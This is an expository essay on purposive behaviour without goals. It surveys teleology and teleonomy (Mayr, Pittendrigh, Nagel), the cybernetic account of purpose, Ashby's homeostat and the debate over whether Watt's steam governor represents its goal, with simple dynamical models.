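# Purposive behaviour in self-organising systems without goals

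## What it means for behaviour to have a purpose

Purposive behaviour tends towards some end and looks as if it happens for the sake of that end. A ball released anywhere on the inside of a bowl rolls back and forth until it comes to rest at the bottom. A sea turtle crawls up a beach, digs a hole and lays her eggs in it. Both reach a characteristic end from many starting points, even if nudged along the way. Yet almost everyone would say that the turtle came ashore *to* lay eggs, while hardly anyone would say that the ball rolled down *to* be at the bottom.

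Many systems neither clearly have a purpose nor clearly lack one. A torpedo steers itself towards a ship, a slime mould finds a short way through a maze, and a flatworm cut into pieces grows back into whole flatworms. Engineers gave the torpedo its target, but nobody gave one to the slime mould or the flatworm, and any goal stored inside them is hard to find. Whether such systems have purposes or only seem to have them depends a good deal on what we mean by a purpose.

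### The worry about future causes

Teleology is the explanation of something by the end it serves. For example, "The turtle came ashore to lay her eggs" explains the turtle's crawl by its result.

When we say that a turtle crawls up the beach to lay her eggs, we explain the crawl by something that happens after it. Causes come before their effects, so the laying cannot be among the causes of the crawl. If a jaguar kills her halfway up the sand, she lays no eggs at all, and the explanation refers to an event that never happens. Yet it still seems a good account of why she was on the beach. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) lists this apparent need for backwards causation among four reasons that the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr gave for teleology's bad reputation in biology. The other three are that teleology assumes a special life force,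 that it conflicts with mechanical explanation, and that it ascribes minds to things that have none.

For humans, the familiar answer to this worry is that the thought of the goal causes the behaviour. Someone who walks to the station to catch a train has the train in mind before she sets out, and that thought makes her walk even if the train has been cancelled. The same answer works for a turtle only if we are willing to say that she has a thought about eggs.

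In the 1970s, the philosopher Larry Wright gave an account of purpose that doesn't require a mind. In his analysis, the function of X is Z when X is there because it does Z, and Z results from X being there. Turtles crawl ashore today because earlier turtles crawled ashore, laid eggs in warm sand and so left descendants that do the same. The eggs that explain a turtle's crawl are those her ancestors laid, so the cause comes before the effect. Wright's analysis explains why turtles have this habit, but not what is happening inside an individual turtle as she crawls.

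### Pittendrigh's word

By the middle of the twentieth century, many biologists were so wary of teleology that they avoided the word "to" when describing what behaviour was for. In a 1958 chapter, Colin Pittendrigh teased his fellow biologists for having said, for a while, that a turtle came ashore *and* laid its eggs, rather than *to* lay them. He thought this caution was mistaken, because biologists can describe a mechanism as end-directed without claiming that the end is a cause. He proposed the adjective "teleonomic" for end-directed systems described in this way.

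Pittendrigh later explained his reasons in a letter to Mayr, reprinted on The Information Philosopher's web page *Pierre Teilhard de Chardin*. He had wanted a way to speak, without giving offence, of the "end-directedness of a perfectly respectable mechanistic system". He also acknowledged a debt to a paper by the cybernetics pioneers Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow, which had persuaded him that people can build a machine that has an end but isn't driven by it from moment to moment. He then distinguished two time scales. Reproduction, the most general biological end, has a causal role in the history of a lineage, since natural selection works through it, but not in the present working of the animal. Pittendrigh thought biologists had got into trouble by confusing the two.

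The word "teleonomy" is older than Pittendrigh knew. In *Teleonomy*, the philosopher Hennig (2011) traces it to the psychologist Floyd Allport, who in 1937 recommended describing a person "teleonomically", by what he seems to be trying to do, instead of by hidden traits that supposedly make him do it. Hennig thinks Allport and Pittendrigh were both right to keep the description of end-directedness separate from its explanation. If a description already contains a theory of the cause, anyone who gives up the theory loses the description too, and has nothing left for a rival theory to explain.

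Description alone, however, is not enough to distinguish the turtle from the ball. Hennig himself points out that "falling over" describes an event by a state it has not yet reached, lying on the ground, and by that standard nearly every process has an end.

### Mayr's classes

Mayr classified processes by what causes them to reach an end. He narrowed Pittendrigh's term *teleonomic* and placed it between two others. A *teleomatic* process reaches its end by natural law alone. Mayr (1992), in *The Idea of Teleology*, gives the examples of a hot iron that cools until it has used up its heat and a falling object that stops when it hits the ground. The ball in the bowl is also teleomatic. A *teleonomic* process owes its direction to a programme, by which Mayr means coded or prearranged information that controls the process and leads it towards a goal. Migration, courtship, the growth of an embryo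 and the turtle's crawl are all teleonomic in this sense.

The remaining category, the "teleological" in the narrow sense, includes conscious deliberation, backward causation and design by a creator, according to Hennig. Deliberate purpose, like that of the traveller with the train in mind, is the part worth keeping, though Mayr had little use for it. In 1992 Mayr listed four categories of his own: natural law, programmes, adapted features of organisms, and the supposed purpose of the cosmos as a whole. (INTERS, an encyclopedia of religion and science, reports five from a 2004 book.) Mayr avoided the words "purpose" and "intention" in his account of animals and plants because he thought they implied human psychology.

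Mayr uses the programme to answer the worry that goals would require future events to cause present ones. The programme is material and exists before the process starts. Because the goal is encoded in it, the later event does not have to act backwards in time. The programme also does not have to be complete at birth. A gosling, for example, hatches ready to follow something and learns from experience what to follow.

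Two philosophers, Ernest Nagel and Eve-Marie Engels, asked why we shouldn't then say that nature has programmed uranium to decay and a stone to fall. Mayr replied that if a stone fell in the mountains and killed a passer-by, Engels would have to say it was programmed to kill. This is a poor reply, because stones don't predictably kill people and Engels had relied on predictability. Mayr's better reply was that any lump of uranium decays by the same law simply because it is uranium, whereas a programme is a particular arrangement of molecules that carries instructions and may be found in only one kind of creature.

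A harder difficulty is that biologists, as Mayr concedes, infer the programme from the behaviour. So "the turtle comes ashore because of her programme" adds little to "turtles regularly come ashore" except the expectation that somebody will one day find the programme. That expectation is reasonable for turtles but may not be for a slime mould in a maze. Hennig objects that because Mayr makes the programme part of the definition of "teleonomic", nobody could ever discover a teleonomic process that runs without one, even though that is the sort of thing one would like to be able to discover. The word is more useful in a wider sense, in which teleonomy is end-directedness that comes from an ordinary mechanism or programme, with no foresight implied.

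Mayr also wavered about machines. In a passage in the archive of the mailing list Darwin-L (1993), he wrote that an animal's action, so far as it rests on the genetic code, is no more and no less purposive than that of a suitably programmed computer. He at first counted loaded dice as teleonomic. By 1992 he had withdrawn this and called human artefacts mere analogues, yet in the same article he maintained that the origin of a programme is irrelevant to its definition. These two positions are hard to reconcile, because if origin is irrelevant, a programme that an engineer wrote should count just as much as one that natural selection shaped.

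### Kant's watch and Kant's tree

In the *Critique of Judgment* (1790), Immanuel Kant argued for treating artefacts and organisms differently. Every part of a watch is there for the sake of the others, and one wheel moves the next, but no wheel produces another, and the watch cannot regrow a lost gear tooth. Its purpose was in the watchmaker's mind. A tree has no maker to give it a purpose. It turns foreign matter into its own substance, its leaves feed the branches that bear them, and it produces other trees. Its parts are cause and effect of one another, and Kant called such a thing a natural purpose.

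Kant held that human beings, given the minds they have, cannot help judging organisms such as trees to have purposes. This judgement guides their inquiries, but it is not knowledge of how nature is in itself, so Kant did not conclude that trees really have purposes. Later writers have tended to take up only one part of this view, looking for purpose either in the way an organism makes and maintains itself or in the person who describes it.

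### Attractors, set points, goals and norms

Self-organisation is the rise of order from interactions among parts, without any part or outside agent directing the whole. For example, heating a thin layer of oil evenly from below makes it break up into a regular pattern of circulating cells. The heat comes from outside, but the pattern arises from interactions within the oil, and no part of the oil directs it.

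An attractor is a state, or a set of states, towards which a system moves from many starting points. The resting place of the ball is one. Treat the ball as a sliding point of mass $m$ and let $x$ be its distance from the bottom. Near the bottom it obeys

$$m\ddot{x} = -kx - c\dot{x},$$

where $k$ measures how sharply the bowl curves and $c$ how much friction there is. Its energy is $E = \tfrac{1}{2}m\dot{x}^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}kx^2$. Differentiating, and putting in the equation of motion, gives $\dot{E} = -c\dot{x}^2$. The energy falls whenever the ball moves and never rises, so the ball can only end up at rest at $x = 0$. Slope and friction do all the work, and no term in the equation stands for the bottom as something to aim at.

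A set point is the value at which a system holds some variable, whether or not that value is stored anywhere. In a sink with the tap running and the drain open, water enters at a steady rate $q$ and, because deeper water drains faster, leaves at a rate of roughly $ah$, where $h$ is the depth and $a$ depends on the drain. The level settles at $h^* = q/a$, where the two rates match. If someone scoops out a jugful, the level rises back to $h^*$, even though no part of the sink records that value. But the sink is a weak regulator, because recovering from a brief disturbance is easier than compensating for a lasting change in the surroundings. Turning the tap shifts the water level permanently, whereas a thermostat keeps a room near twenty degrees on both mild and cold nights.

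The thermostat also has a represented goal: its dial stands for the end state and steers behaviour because it does. Setting the dial to twenty-three degrees brings the room to that temperature. The dial stands for a temperature because the thermostat compares the room with the setting and acts on the difference. Control over the outcome is not enough, since the tap also changes the water level in the sink, but the sink makes no such comparison. How far good control needs such a comparison is disputed.

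A norm is a standard by which a system's behaviour can succeed or fail. A turtle that turns back at a sea wall has failed at something, whereas a ball that sticks to chewing gum halfway down has not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a theory of biological function is usually expected to distinguish function from malfunction and to exclude lucky uses, such as that of noses for holding up glasses. Robert Cummins does not accept the first requirement. He identifies a part's function with what it contributes to some capacity of the larger system, and says that a heart too damaged to circulate enough blood simply lacks that function. If he is right, some of what looks like failure in nature is only the absence of a capacity.

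### Four positions and four questions

Agency is the capacity to act for an end, but the main views differ on what it requires. Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow argued in 1943 that behaviour is enough if feedback from the goal controls it. Ernst Mayr requires the goal to be represented in a programme that contains a blueprint of the end. Matteo Mossio and like-minded philosophers of biology ground purposes in self-maintenance, where a part helps to maintain the system that maintains it, while other philosophers require a history of natural selection instead. For Daniel Dennett, a system is an agent if treating it as one, which he calls taking the intentional stance, predicts what it will do better than the alternatives.

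The ball and the turtle are no help in choosing between these views, because all four can count the turtle's behaviour as purposive and the ball's as not. The torpedo is harder to classify. It steers by feedback, and a sailor would be wise to treat it as if it wanted to hit him, but it does nothing to maintain itself and does not reproduce.

Four questions help with such cases. The first is whether the system reaches its end despite disturbance, and despite which disturbances. The second is whether the end is represented anywhere, so that changing the representation would send the system somewhere else. The third is whose end it is. It might belong to a designer, a user, an onlooker or the system itself, and these ends can conflict. A torpedo that hits its target achieves its user's end but is itself destroyed. The fourth is what separates the system from its surroundings. A turtle has a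 skin and a shell, but the boundary is less clear for the ball in the bowl. The low point that the ball "seeks" is a feature of the bowl, so one has to decide whether the system is the ball alone or the ball and bowl together. Some theorists hope to settle such matters with the Markov blanket, a statistical boundary that can be defined even where there is no skin.

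## Purpose as feedback in the homing torpedo and Ashby's homeostat

A homing torpedo picks up the noise of a ship and steers towards it. If the ship changes course, so does the torpedo. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) used machines like this to argue that purpose is a respectable scientific notion. According to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, their short essay grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device to forecast where an enemy plane would be when a shell arrived.

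### The 1943 classification

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow consider only what goes into a thing and what comes out, not how it works inside. They start by counting as behaviour any change in a thing, relative to its surroundings, that an observer can detect from outside, and then narrow this category.

Behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the energy. A thrown stone is passive, because all its energy comes from the throw. Active behaviour is purposeful if we can interpret it as directed to a goal. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" defines a goal as a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event. Purposeful behaviour is teleological if it is controlled by negative feedback, in which the gap between the present state and the goal drives a correction that reduces it. A frog's strike at a fly is purposeful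 but not teleological, because it is too quick for the frog to adjust. Teleological behaviour can also be predictive. A cat runs towards where the mouse is about to be, whereas an amoeba moves towards where the source it is following is now.

The torpedo is active because it carries its own fuel, purposeful because its run ends in contact with a ship, and teleological because sound from the ship corrects its course. A clock is not purposeful, even though somebody designed it for a purpose, because its hands do not move towards a final condition. A gun is not purposeful either, because it fires just as readily without a target. Rosenblueth and colleagues call the torpedo "intrinsically purposeful", by contrast, because seeking a target is part of how it works. They do not mean that the purpose belongs to the torpedo rather than to the navy.

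A simple model shows what the feedback does. Let $\theta$ be the angle between the torpedo's heading and the direction of a distant ship, and suppose the rudder turns the torpedo at a rate proportional to that angle:

$$\dot\theta(t) = -K\theta(t), \qquad \theta(t) = \theta_0 e^{-Kt}.$$

The error shrinks towards zero from any starting angle $\theta_0$, including the new angle after a wave knocks the torpedo off course. If the steering instead responds to the error as it was $\tau$ seconds ago, then $\dot\theta(t) = -K\theta(t-\tau)$. When $K\tau$ is greater than $\pi/2$, or about 1.57, the torpedo overshoots by more each time and misses. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe growing swings of this kind and compare them with those of a patient with cerebellar disease, whose hand shakes more and more as he brings a glass of water to his mouth.

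The torpedo needs no future causes, since the sound that turns it left the ship before it turned. But "goal" can mean either the ship or hitting the ship, and only the ship can be a source of signals, because the hit has not happened yet.

"Feedback" is ambiguous too. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" classes the frog's strike as purposeful behaviour without feedback, but also states that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require it. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, suggests that the paper conflates a signal that only starts a movement with signals that keep adjusting it.

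### Taylor's objections and the missing mouse

The philosopher Richard Taylor thought these definitions were too broad. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), he pointed out that they count a perfectly still object as "behaving" if other things move around it. He also noted that they leave "correlation" undefined. In ordinary use, two things are correlated if they stand in some mutual relation, and anything that comes to a stop stands in some relation to something. A car that runs out of petrol beside a tree has reached a definite position relative to the tree, but nobody thinks the tree was its goal. Taylor suspected that we can identify the goal of a lifeless thing only by tacitly bringing in human purposes.

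Rosenblueth and Wiener replied the same year. They rebuked Taylor for not saying what he himself meant by purpose, and they revised their classification. Nahas reports that it now included passive purposeful behaviour, such as the movement of a compass needle or a weighted roulette wheel. The 1943 version had at least excluded a ball settling in a bowl, because the ball is passive. But a compass needle pushed away from north swings back and settles in much the same way, with magnetism in place of gravity, so if the needle is purposeful, it is hard to see why the ball is not.

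Taylor then proposed that behaviour is purposeful when the one behaving desires something and believes, perhaps without ever thinking about it, that the behaviour will bring it about. This definition excludes the compass and the torpedo, but it also means that a turtle can act purposefully only if it has beliefs.

In the late 1950s, another philosopher, Israel Scheffler, raised the problem of the missing goal object. A cat crouches at an empty mousehole, waiting for a mouse. No mouse is sending signals, so feedback from a mouse cannot be controlling the cat. There is no cream in the hole either, and the 1943 account cannot explain why the cat is waiting for a mouse rather than for cream.

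A decoy causes similar trouble for the torpedo. If a ship tows a noisy float and the torpedo follows it, the signals come from the float. On the 1943 account the float is then the goal and the torpedo has succeeded, whereas the sailors would say that they had fooled it. The account was supposed to need only inputs and outputs. Answering that something inside the cat stands for a mouse, or that the navy built the torpedo to sink ships, goes beyond them.

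### Nagel's repair

Ernest Nagel tried to explain purpose in observable terms without requiring signals from a goal object. In his account, set out in 1961 and developed in 1977, a goal-directed system shows plasticity, meaning that it can reach the same end from different starting points or by different routes. It also shows persistence, meaning that changes in the system compensate for disturbances that would otherwise take it off course. Nagel also required the variables involved to be independent, so that the value of one at a given moment does not by itself fix the values of the others.

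His standard example is the water in human blood, which stays at about 90 per cent. If there is too much, the kidneys remove some, and if there is too little, water passes into the blood from the muscles. Nothing in physics guarantees that the kidneys will respond, and diseased kidneys may not. Their usual response therefore depends on how the body is organised.

These criteria suit Scheffler's cat fairly well, because they concern what she would do if a mouse came out to the left or the right. The ball in the bowl meets two of them, since it reaches the bottom from anywhere on the side and returns after a push. But it fails the test of independence, because its distance $x$ from the bottom completely determines the force pulling it back, $-kx$. A ball two centimetres from the bottom, for example, cannot be pulled back with the force that acts at one centimetre.

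But the temperature of a room also determines whether a working thermostat turns the heating on. We call the temperature and the heating independent because we could cut the wire between them, but we could also change $k$ by putting the ball in a flatter bowl. To exclude the ball from goal-directed systems, Nagel has to distinguish links that hold by a law of nature from links that hold because of how something is built, and the ball's tendency to return to the bottom depends on both.

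Failure is also a problem for Nagel, because a cat hunting in a house without mice has no route to a mouse. He can reply that the cat would catch one under other conditions, but somebody has to decide which conditions count, and a broad enough choice would make almost anything goal-directed.

### How the homeostat works

The torpedo's feedback works only if someone connects it the right way round. If the rudder wires are swapped, $K$ becomes negative and every correction increases the error. The English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby wanted to know how an animal gets such connections right when they are not inborn. In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby (1952) describes a kitten that may walk almost into the first fire it meets, or spit at it, but later settles at a comfortable distance. He built a machine, the homeostat, to show how blind changes could produce this sort of improvement.

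The homeostat has four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. The magnet carries a wire that dips into a trough of water with an electrode at each end, and the wire picks up a voltage that depends on the magnet's angle. The unit sends a current proportional to that angle to the other three units and back to itself. The current flows through coils that twist the magnets, so moving any one magnet changes the turning force on all four.

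If the water supplies enough drag, each magnet moves at a speed roughly proportional to the total twist on it. With $x_i$ for the angle of magnet $i$, measured from its central position,

$$\dot x_i = \sum_{j=1}^{4} a_{ij}x_j,$$

where $a_{ij}$ is the effect of unit $j$ on unit $i$. Its sign depends on which way the current enters the coil, and its size on how much of the current gets through. A single unit acting on itself obeys $\dot x = ax$, so its magnet returns to the centre if $a$ is negative and runs away if $a$ is positive. With four units, stability depends on all sixteen numbers together, and no single number is right or wrong by itself.

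Another mechanism changes the values of $a_{ij}$. Ashby called the quantities that an animal must keep within limits to stay alive "essential variables". In the homeostat, the angles of the magnets represent these variables, and the limits are about 45 degrees either side of the centre. When a magnet passes its limit, a relay closes and a rotary switch in that unit steps to its next position, which sets new values. The switch keeps stepping until the magnet returns within its limits.

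Each switch has 25 positions, so the four together give $25^4 = 390{,}625$ combinations. Ashby took the values from a published table of random numbers, but only the values are random. The switches step through their positions in order, and the present angles and switch positions determine what the machine does next.

Ashby called a system of this kind ultrastable. Like an ordinary stable system, it can return to equilibrium after a disturbance with its connections unchanged. It also changes its connections when its main variables go out of bounds, and stops once those variables stay within bounds. The homeostat needs no record of which combinations of connections work, because a bad one drives a magnet to its limit, which triggers a switch to another.

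### What the homeostat did when Ashby reversed its wiring

Ashby began with one unit connected to itself. He pushed its magnet aside and it returned to the centre. Then he reversed the connection. This time the magnet moved away from the centre, the switch moved one step, and the new position happened to be stable. When he reversed the connection a second time, the next three switch positions failed and the fourth worked. The second reversal had restored the original wiring, so the original switch position would have worked again, but the machine had kept no record of it.

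With two units, Ashby controlled the effect of unit 1 on unit 2 by hand and left the effect of unit 2 on unit 1 to a switch. A simplified model shows what the switch had to find. Suppose each magnet, left alone, drifts back to the centre at a rate $c > 0$:

$$\dot x_1 = -cx_1 + bx_2, \qquad \dot x_2 = dx_1 - cx_2.$$

The pair is stable when $bd < c^2$. This always holds if $b$ and $d$ have opposite signs, because a push from unit 1 comes back to it as a push the other way. Reversing $d$ makes $bd$ positive, and both magnets run away unless the connections are weak. Reversing $b$ as well makes the pair stable again. In Ashby's recording, the switch reversed the effect of unit 2 on unit 1, compensating for his own reversal. It took one step the first time and three the next. In a loop of three units, reversing one link likewise led a switch to reverse another.

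In another test, Ashby joined two of the magnets with a light glass fibre so that they had to move together. The machine became unstable, then searched until it found a stable combination of switch settings. When he removed the fibre, the machine became unstable again, because the switches had settled on values that were stable only with the fibre in place.

How long such a search lasts depends on how common the stable combinations are. If a fraction $p$ of all combinations is stable and they come up in no special order, the search takes about $1/p$ trials on average. Trying all 390,625 at one a second would take four and a half days. In *Ashby's mobile homeostat*, Battle simulated a robot controlled by a homeostat and found that the search took longer with more units.

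Ashby also compared the homeostat with an aircraft's automatic pilot. An ordinary autopilot connected to the ailerons the wrong way round would make a small roll worse and never correct the error. A homeostat connected the same way would also worsen the roll at first. Once the roll was large enough to set its switches moving, it would search for a setting that levelled the plane, though the plane would have to survive the search.

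### Ashby's argument of 1962

Ashby (1962) went much further in *Principles of the self-organizing system*, claiming that every isolated, deterministic system with unchanging laws will develop "organisms that are adapted to their environments" (quoted in Principia Cybernetica Web's *Principle of Self-Organization*). He started from the premise that systems in general go to equilibrium. Most states are not equilibria, so a system leaves many states before it settles in one of a few. Ashby called this selection because the system rejects the states it leaves and retains the one it stays in. The same reasoning applies to the parts of a large system. Parts that their surroundings break up or alter disappear, so the parts that remain are adapted in the sense that they can withstand their surroundings.

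Ashby's illustration was a computer store full of random digits. The computer repeatedly picks two digits, multiplies them and replaces the first with the last digit of the product. For example, 7 times 8 is 56, so the 7 becomes a 6. An even digit always stays even, while an odd digit becomes even when it is multiplied by an even digit, so the store gradually fills with even digits. Zero times anything is zero, so zeros never change and they eventually replace all the other digits, although the programmer wrote no instruction to favour them.

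The argument's premise is weak because, without friction, the ball in the bowl would roll back and forth for ever and no selection would take place.

Another is that "adapted" has come to mean very little, since it now covers a ball at the bottom of a bowl and a store full of zeros. In *Goal Directedness, Chemical Organizations, and Cybernetic Mechanisms*, Busseniers, Veloz and Heylighen (2021) accept the principle that any dynamic system ends up in an attractor. But they contrast the ball's resting place with the end states of bacteria and people, which are far from equilibrium. Reaching and maintaining these states takes a continuing supply of energy, and a bacterium that reaches equilibrium with its surroundings is dead.

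Despite his title, Ashby denied that a machine or an organism can change its own organisation, by which he meant the rule that takes a system from each state to the next. If this rule seems to change, we can write the next state as $s_{t+1} = f(s_t, u_t)$, where $u_t$ stands for the rule in force at time $t$. If something outside the system changes $u$, the system has not reorganised itself. If the change comes from inside, then $u_{t+1} = g(s_t, u_t)$ for some $g$, and $f$ and $g$ together make up a single rule for $s$ and $u$ that never changes.

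In the homeostat, $s$ is the four angles and $u$ the four switch positions. Someone who watches only the magnets sees the machine spontaneously change its way of behaving, but anyone watching all eight variables sees one fixed rule. Ashby (1947), in *Principles of the Self-Organizing Dynamic System*, had earlier asked whether a machine could be determinate and still reorganise itself spontaneously, and the two ways of watching show why people had disagreed about this. Ashby's denial still allows self-organisation like that in heated oil, where a pattern forms while the rule stays the same.

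### What the designer supplied

Ashby supplied the homeostat's circuits, the limits at 45 degrees, the list of values and the relay that moves a switch to its next position, but not the combination that would stabilise any particular wiring, or a remedy for reversed connections. He thought of complications such as the glass fibre only after he had built the machine. He reckoned that an ordinary linear system with a thousand variables needs at least a thousand correct adjustments to be stable, whereas the designer of an ultrastable one has to specify only about six things.

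The homeostat finds its own way to reach a goal that Ashby chose. He could have set the magnets' limits at 30 degrees instead, and a magnet at 50 degrees does the machine no harm. An animal dies if its temperature goes too far out of bounds, which is why philosophers who ground norms in self-maintenance see a difference in kind between the animal and the machine.

Nahas argues that a purpose given from outside presupposes someone with purposes of their own, so no account modelled on artefacts can explain what purpose is. This is a good objection to treating the torpedo as a complete model of purpose, but a weaker one to the more modest claim that torpedoes and animals reach their ends by the same kind of mechanism, regardless of whose ends they are.

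It is also unclear whether the homeostat represents its goal. The relay responds when a magnet passes a fixed limit, so the limit works as a crude stored standard. Moving it would change when the machine starts to search. But nothing in the machine specifies in advance which combinations are stable. Ashby and Roger Conant later argued, however, that every good regulator must be a model of the system it regulates.

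## The steam-engine governor and whether control needs a represented goal

A centrifugal governor keeps a steam engine running at a nearly steady speed, yet it contains no obvious model of the engine or record of the right speed. James Watt took the idea from windmills. Two centuries later, his governor became the standard example in a dispute about whether minds, and controllers in general, must contain representations.

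### How the governor holds the speed

A steam engine turns a flywheel, which drives the machines in a factory. If workers disconnect some of the machines, the load drops and the engine speeds up. To counter this, Watt geared an upright spindle to the flywheel and hinged two arms to the spindle, each with a metal ball at its end. The faster the spindle turns, the higher the arms swing. A linkage closes the steam valve as the arms rise and opens it as they fall.

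Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg (2020), in *Predictions in the eye of the beholder*, describe the governor and engine with two equations. If $\psi$ is the angle of the arms from the vertical and $\omega$ is the speed of the flywheel,

$$\ddot\psi = \left(n^2\omega^2\cos\psi - \frac{g}{l}\right)\sin\psi - \frac{b}{m}\dot\psi, \qquad I\dot\omega = k\cos\psi - G.$$

In the first equation, the spin raises the arms, gravity $g$ lowers them and friction $b$ slows their movement. Here $n$ is the gear ratio, $l$ is the length of the arms and $m$ is the mass of each ball. In the second equation, the engine speeds up when the turning force from the steam, $k\cos\psi$, exceeds the load $G$. A heavier flywheel has a larger $I$, so the speed changes more slowly.

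At a steady speed nothing on the left-hand side is changing, so $\cos\psi_0 = G/k$ and

$$\omega_0 = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\frac{gk}{lG}}.$$

No single part of the machine holds this value, which depends on the gears, the arms, the steam, gravity and the load. If the load rises by 10 per cent, the engine settles at a speed about 5 per cent lower. With a fixed valve instead of a governor, the engine in these equations would keep slowing down for as long as the load exceeded the force of the steam.

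After a small disturbance, the engine returns to its steady speed only if the arms also have enough friction, meaning $b/m > 2G/(I\omega_0)$. With less friction, the arms overshoot and the speed oscillates more and more widely, much like the torpedo whose steering responds too late.

### Van Gelder's argument and Bechtel's reply

In 1995, the philosopher Tim van Gelder used the governor to challenge the view that thinking is computation on internal representations. He imagined a computational governor that does the same job in steps. It measures the speed of the flywheel and compares it with the desired speed. If the two differ, it measures the steam pressure, calculates how much the pressure should change, works out how far to move the valve, moves it and starts again. Watt's governor has no such sequence, and van Gelder argued that it contains no representations either.

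The obvious objection is that the angle of the arms represents the speed of the engine, as the philosopher Bechtel argues in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*. On his account, one thing represents another if it carries information about the other for a user and is there to do so. The arm angle carries information about the speed of the flywheel, and the valve uses that information.

Van Gelder pointed out that engineers explain the governor without mentioning representations. Bechtel replies that their explanations rely on the idea of representation even if they omit the word. The speed of a flywheel cannot by itself open or close a valve, so Watt added the arms to turn speed into a position that the linkage could use.

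Van Gelder also argued that the arm angle does not correlate properly with the speed, because the arms lag behind whenever the speed is changing. But representations can be out of date or wrong. Bechtel borrows the philosopher Ruth Millikan's example of an alarm built to detect radiation leaks, which represents leaks even if it has only ever given false alarms.

Van Gelder thought his deepest argument was that arm angle and engine speed continuously determine each other, a relationship too subtle for the notion of representation to capture. Bechtel sees no conflict, because one thing can stand in for another while also helping to change it. This seems right, since a driver's view of the road guides her steering even as her steering changes that view.

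If someone holds the arms up while the engine is running slowly, the valve closes as it would for a fast engine. This also favours Bechtel's view that the arms are a representation, although any chain of levers behaves the same way. *Representation in Dynamical Systems* (2021) suggests that people are uneasy about calling the arms a representation because every part of the governor acts on the next by force. Bechtel can answer that whether the arms represent anything depends on why they are there. His account then depends on Watt's intentions, and an identical device that came together by accident would represent nothing.

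Horsman, Stepney and colleagues (2026) argue in *When does a control system compute?* that the governor computes. In their view, a physical system computes when something, not necessarily a person, uses it to obtain the result of an abstract calculation. In a control system, they take this user to be whatever the controller regulates, in this case the engine. If they are right, van Gelder needs a different example of a system that doesn't compute. However, they find some computation in every control system, including a heating system that a person operates by hand, so their result does little to distinguish the governor from other control systems.

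Even if the arm angle represents a speed, it represents the engine's actual speed rather than the desired one. Van Gelder's imaginary governor represents both, because it measures the actual speed and compares it with a "desired speed". Bechtel finds a counterpart in Watt's governor only for the measurement.

### Two tanks with the same behaviour

Whether a controller contains a model of its surroundings is a separate question from whether it contains its goal. A weather-forecasting program models the atmosphere but has no goal for it, while a thermostat stores a target temperature but may contain no information about the walls, windows or weather.

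Suppose water runs into a tank at 6 litres a minute and drains out at $0.5h$ litres a minute, where $h$ is the level and each unit of level holds one litre. Then

$$\dot h = 6 - 0.5h,$$

and the level settles at 12. A second tank has a device that stores the number 12, measures the level and adjusts the tap to make the net flow into the tank $0.5(12 - h)$. Multiplied out, this is $6 - 0.5h$ again. If both tanks start at level $h_0$, both follow the curve $h(t) = 12 + (h_0 - 12)e^{-0.5t}$. Even the taps look the same, because the device has to let in $0.5(12-h) + 0.5h = 6$ litres a minute at every level.

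Nobody could tell by watching which tank has a number stored in it, but widening both drains reveals the difference. When the drain coefficient rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the first tank settles at 10, where the drain again removes 6 litres a minute. The tank with the device returns to 12, because the device still controls the net flow, and its tap now lets in 7.2 litres a minute.

It shows directly that the device compensates for the drain, which is not quite the same as storing a goal. A third tank might have a device that cannot measure the net flow. This device stores the goal, 12, and the drain's coefficient, 0.5, and calculates the inflow from these and the level. It therefore always lets in 6 litres a minute, and when the drain widens, the level falls to 10, as it does in the plain tank. The device has a represented goal and a small model of its surroundings, but the model is now out of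 date. The goal and the model are separate numbers, and changing them has different effects. Correcting the stored coefficient to 0.6 returns the level to 12. With the coefficient correct, changing the stored goal to 15 brings the level to 15.

Turning a tap can also change the level. In the plain tank, an inflow of 7.5 litres a minute raises the level to 15 with the old drain, but only to 12.5 with the wider one. The tap setting fixes only the inflow, so the level also depends on the drain. In the second tank, the number in the device fixes the level whichever drain is in place.

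An overflow pipe is harder to classify. Suppose its rim is at 12 and the tap lets in 10 litres a minute. The level stays at about 12 with either drain, because the pipe carries off the excess. Sawing two units off the pipe lowers the level to about 10. The rim fixes the level as reliably as a stored number does, but it seems odd to say the rim *stands for* a level, since it is just where the water spills. Interventions are good evidence about represented goals, but we also need to know something about how the parts work.

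A change of load affects the governor much as a change of drain affects the plain tank, although the governor regulates much better. The engine still runs more slowly under a heavier load. Changing the gear ratio $n$ alters the speed, but no gear ratio stands for the same speed under every load. So van Gelder seems to be right that the governor has no represented goal, even if Bechtel is right that the angle of the arms represents the engine's speed.

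### Reading the governor as a predictor

The governor can also look as if it predicts the engine. Active inference, a theory associated with the free-energy principle, describes both perception and action as ways of reducing the error in a system's predictions. Baltieri and colleagues worked out what a governor would have to expect of its engine for this description to fit:

$$\psi = x + z, \qquad x' = -\alpha(x - \psi_0) + w.$$

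Here $x$ is a hidden state of the engine, $z$ and $w$ are noise, and $x'$ is the rate at which $x$ changes. The governor "observes" the arm angle $\psi$ and "expects" the hidden state to move towards $\psi_0$ at a rate set by $\alpha$. Let $\mu$ be its estimate of $x$. When the estimate is steady, the prediction error to be reduced is, apart from a constant,

$$F = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\pi_z(\psi - \mu)^2 + \pi_w\alpha^2(\mu - \psi_0)^2\right],$$

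where the weights $\pi_z$ and $\pi_w$ are larger when there is less noise. The governor can reduce $F$ by changing its estimate or by moving the valve. The best estimate is

$$\mu = \frac{\pi_z\psi + \pi_w\alpha^2\psi_0}{\pi_z + \pi_w\alpha^2}.$$

If $\alpha$ is very large, this is practically $\psi_0$, whatever the arms are doing. Nearly all the correction then has to come from action, which changes at a rate proportional to the gap between $\psi$ and $\psi_0$. The real engine's speed also changes at a rate proportional to this gap when it is close to its steady value.

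The expected angle $\psi_0$ occupies the same place in these equations as the stored 12 in the tank's device. But $\cos\psi_0 = G/k$, so the angle changes whenever the load does. No part of the governor stores it, and the equations contain a goal only because the people who wrote them included one.

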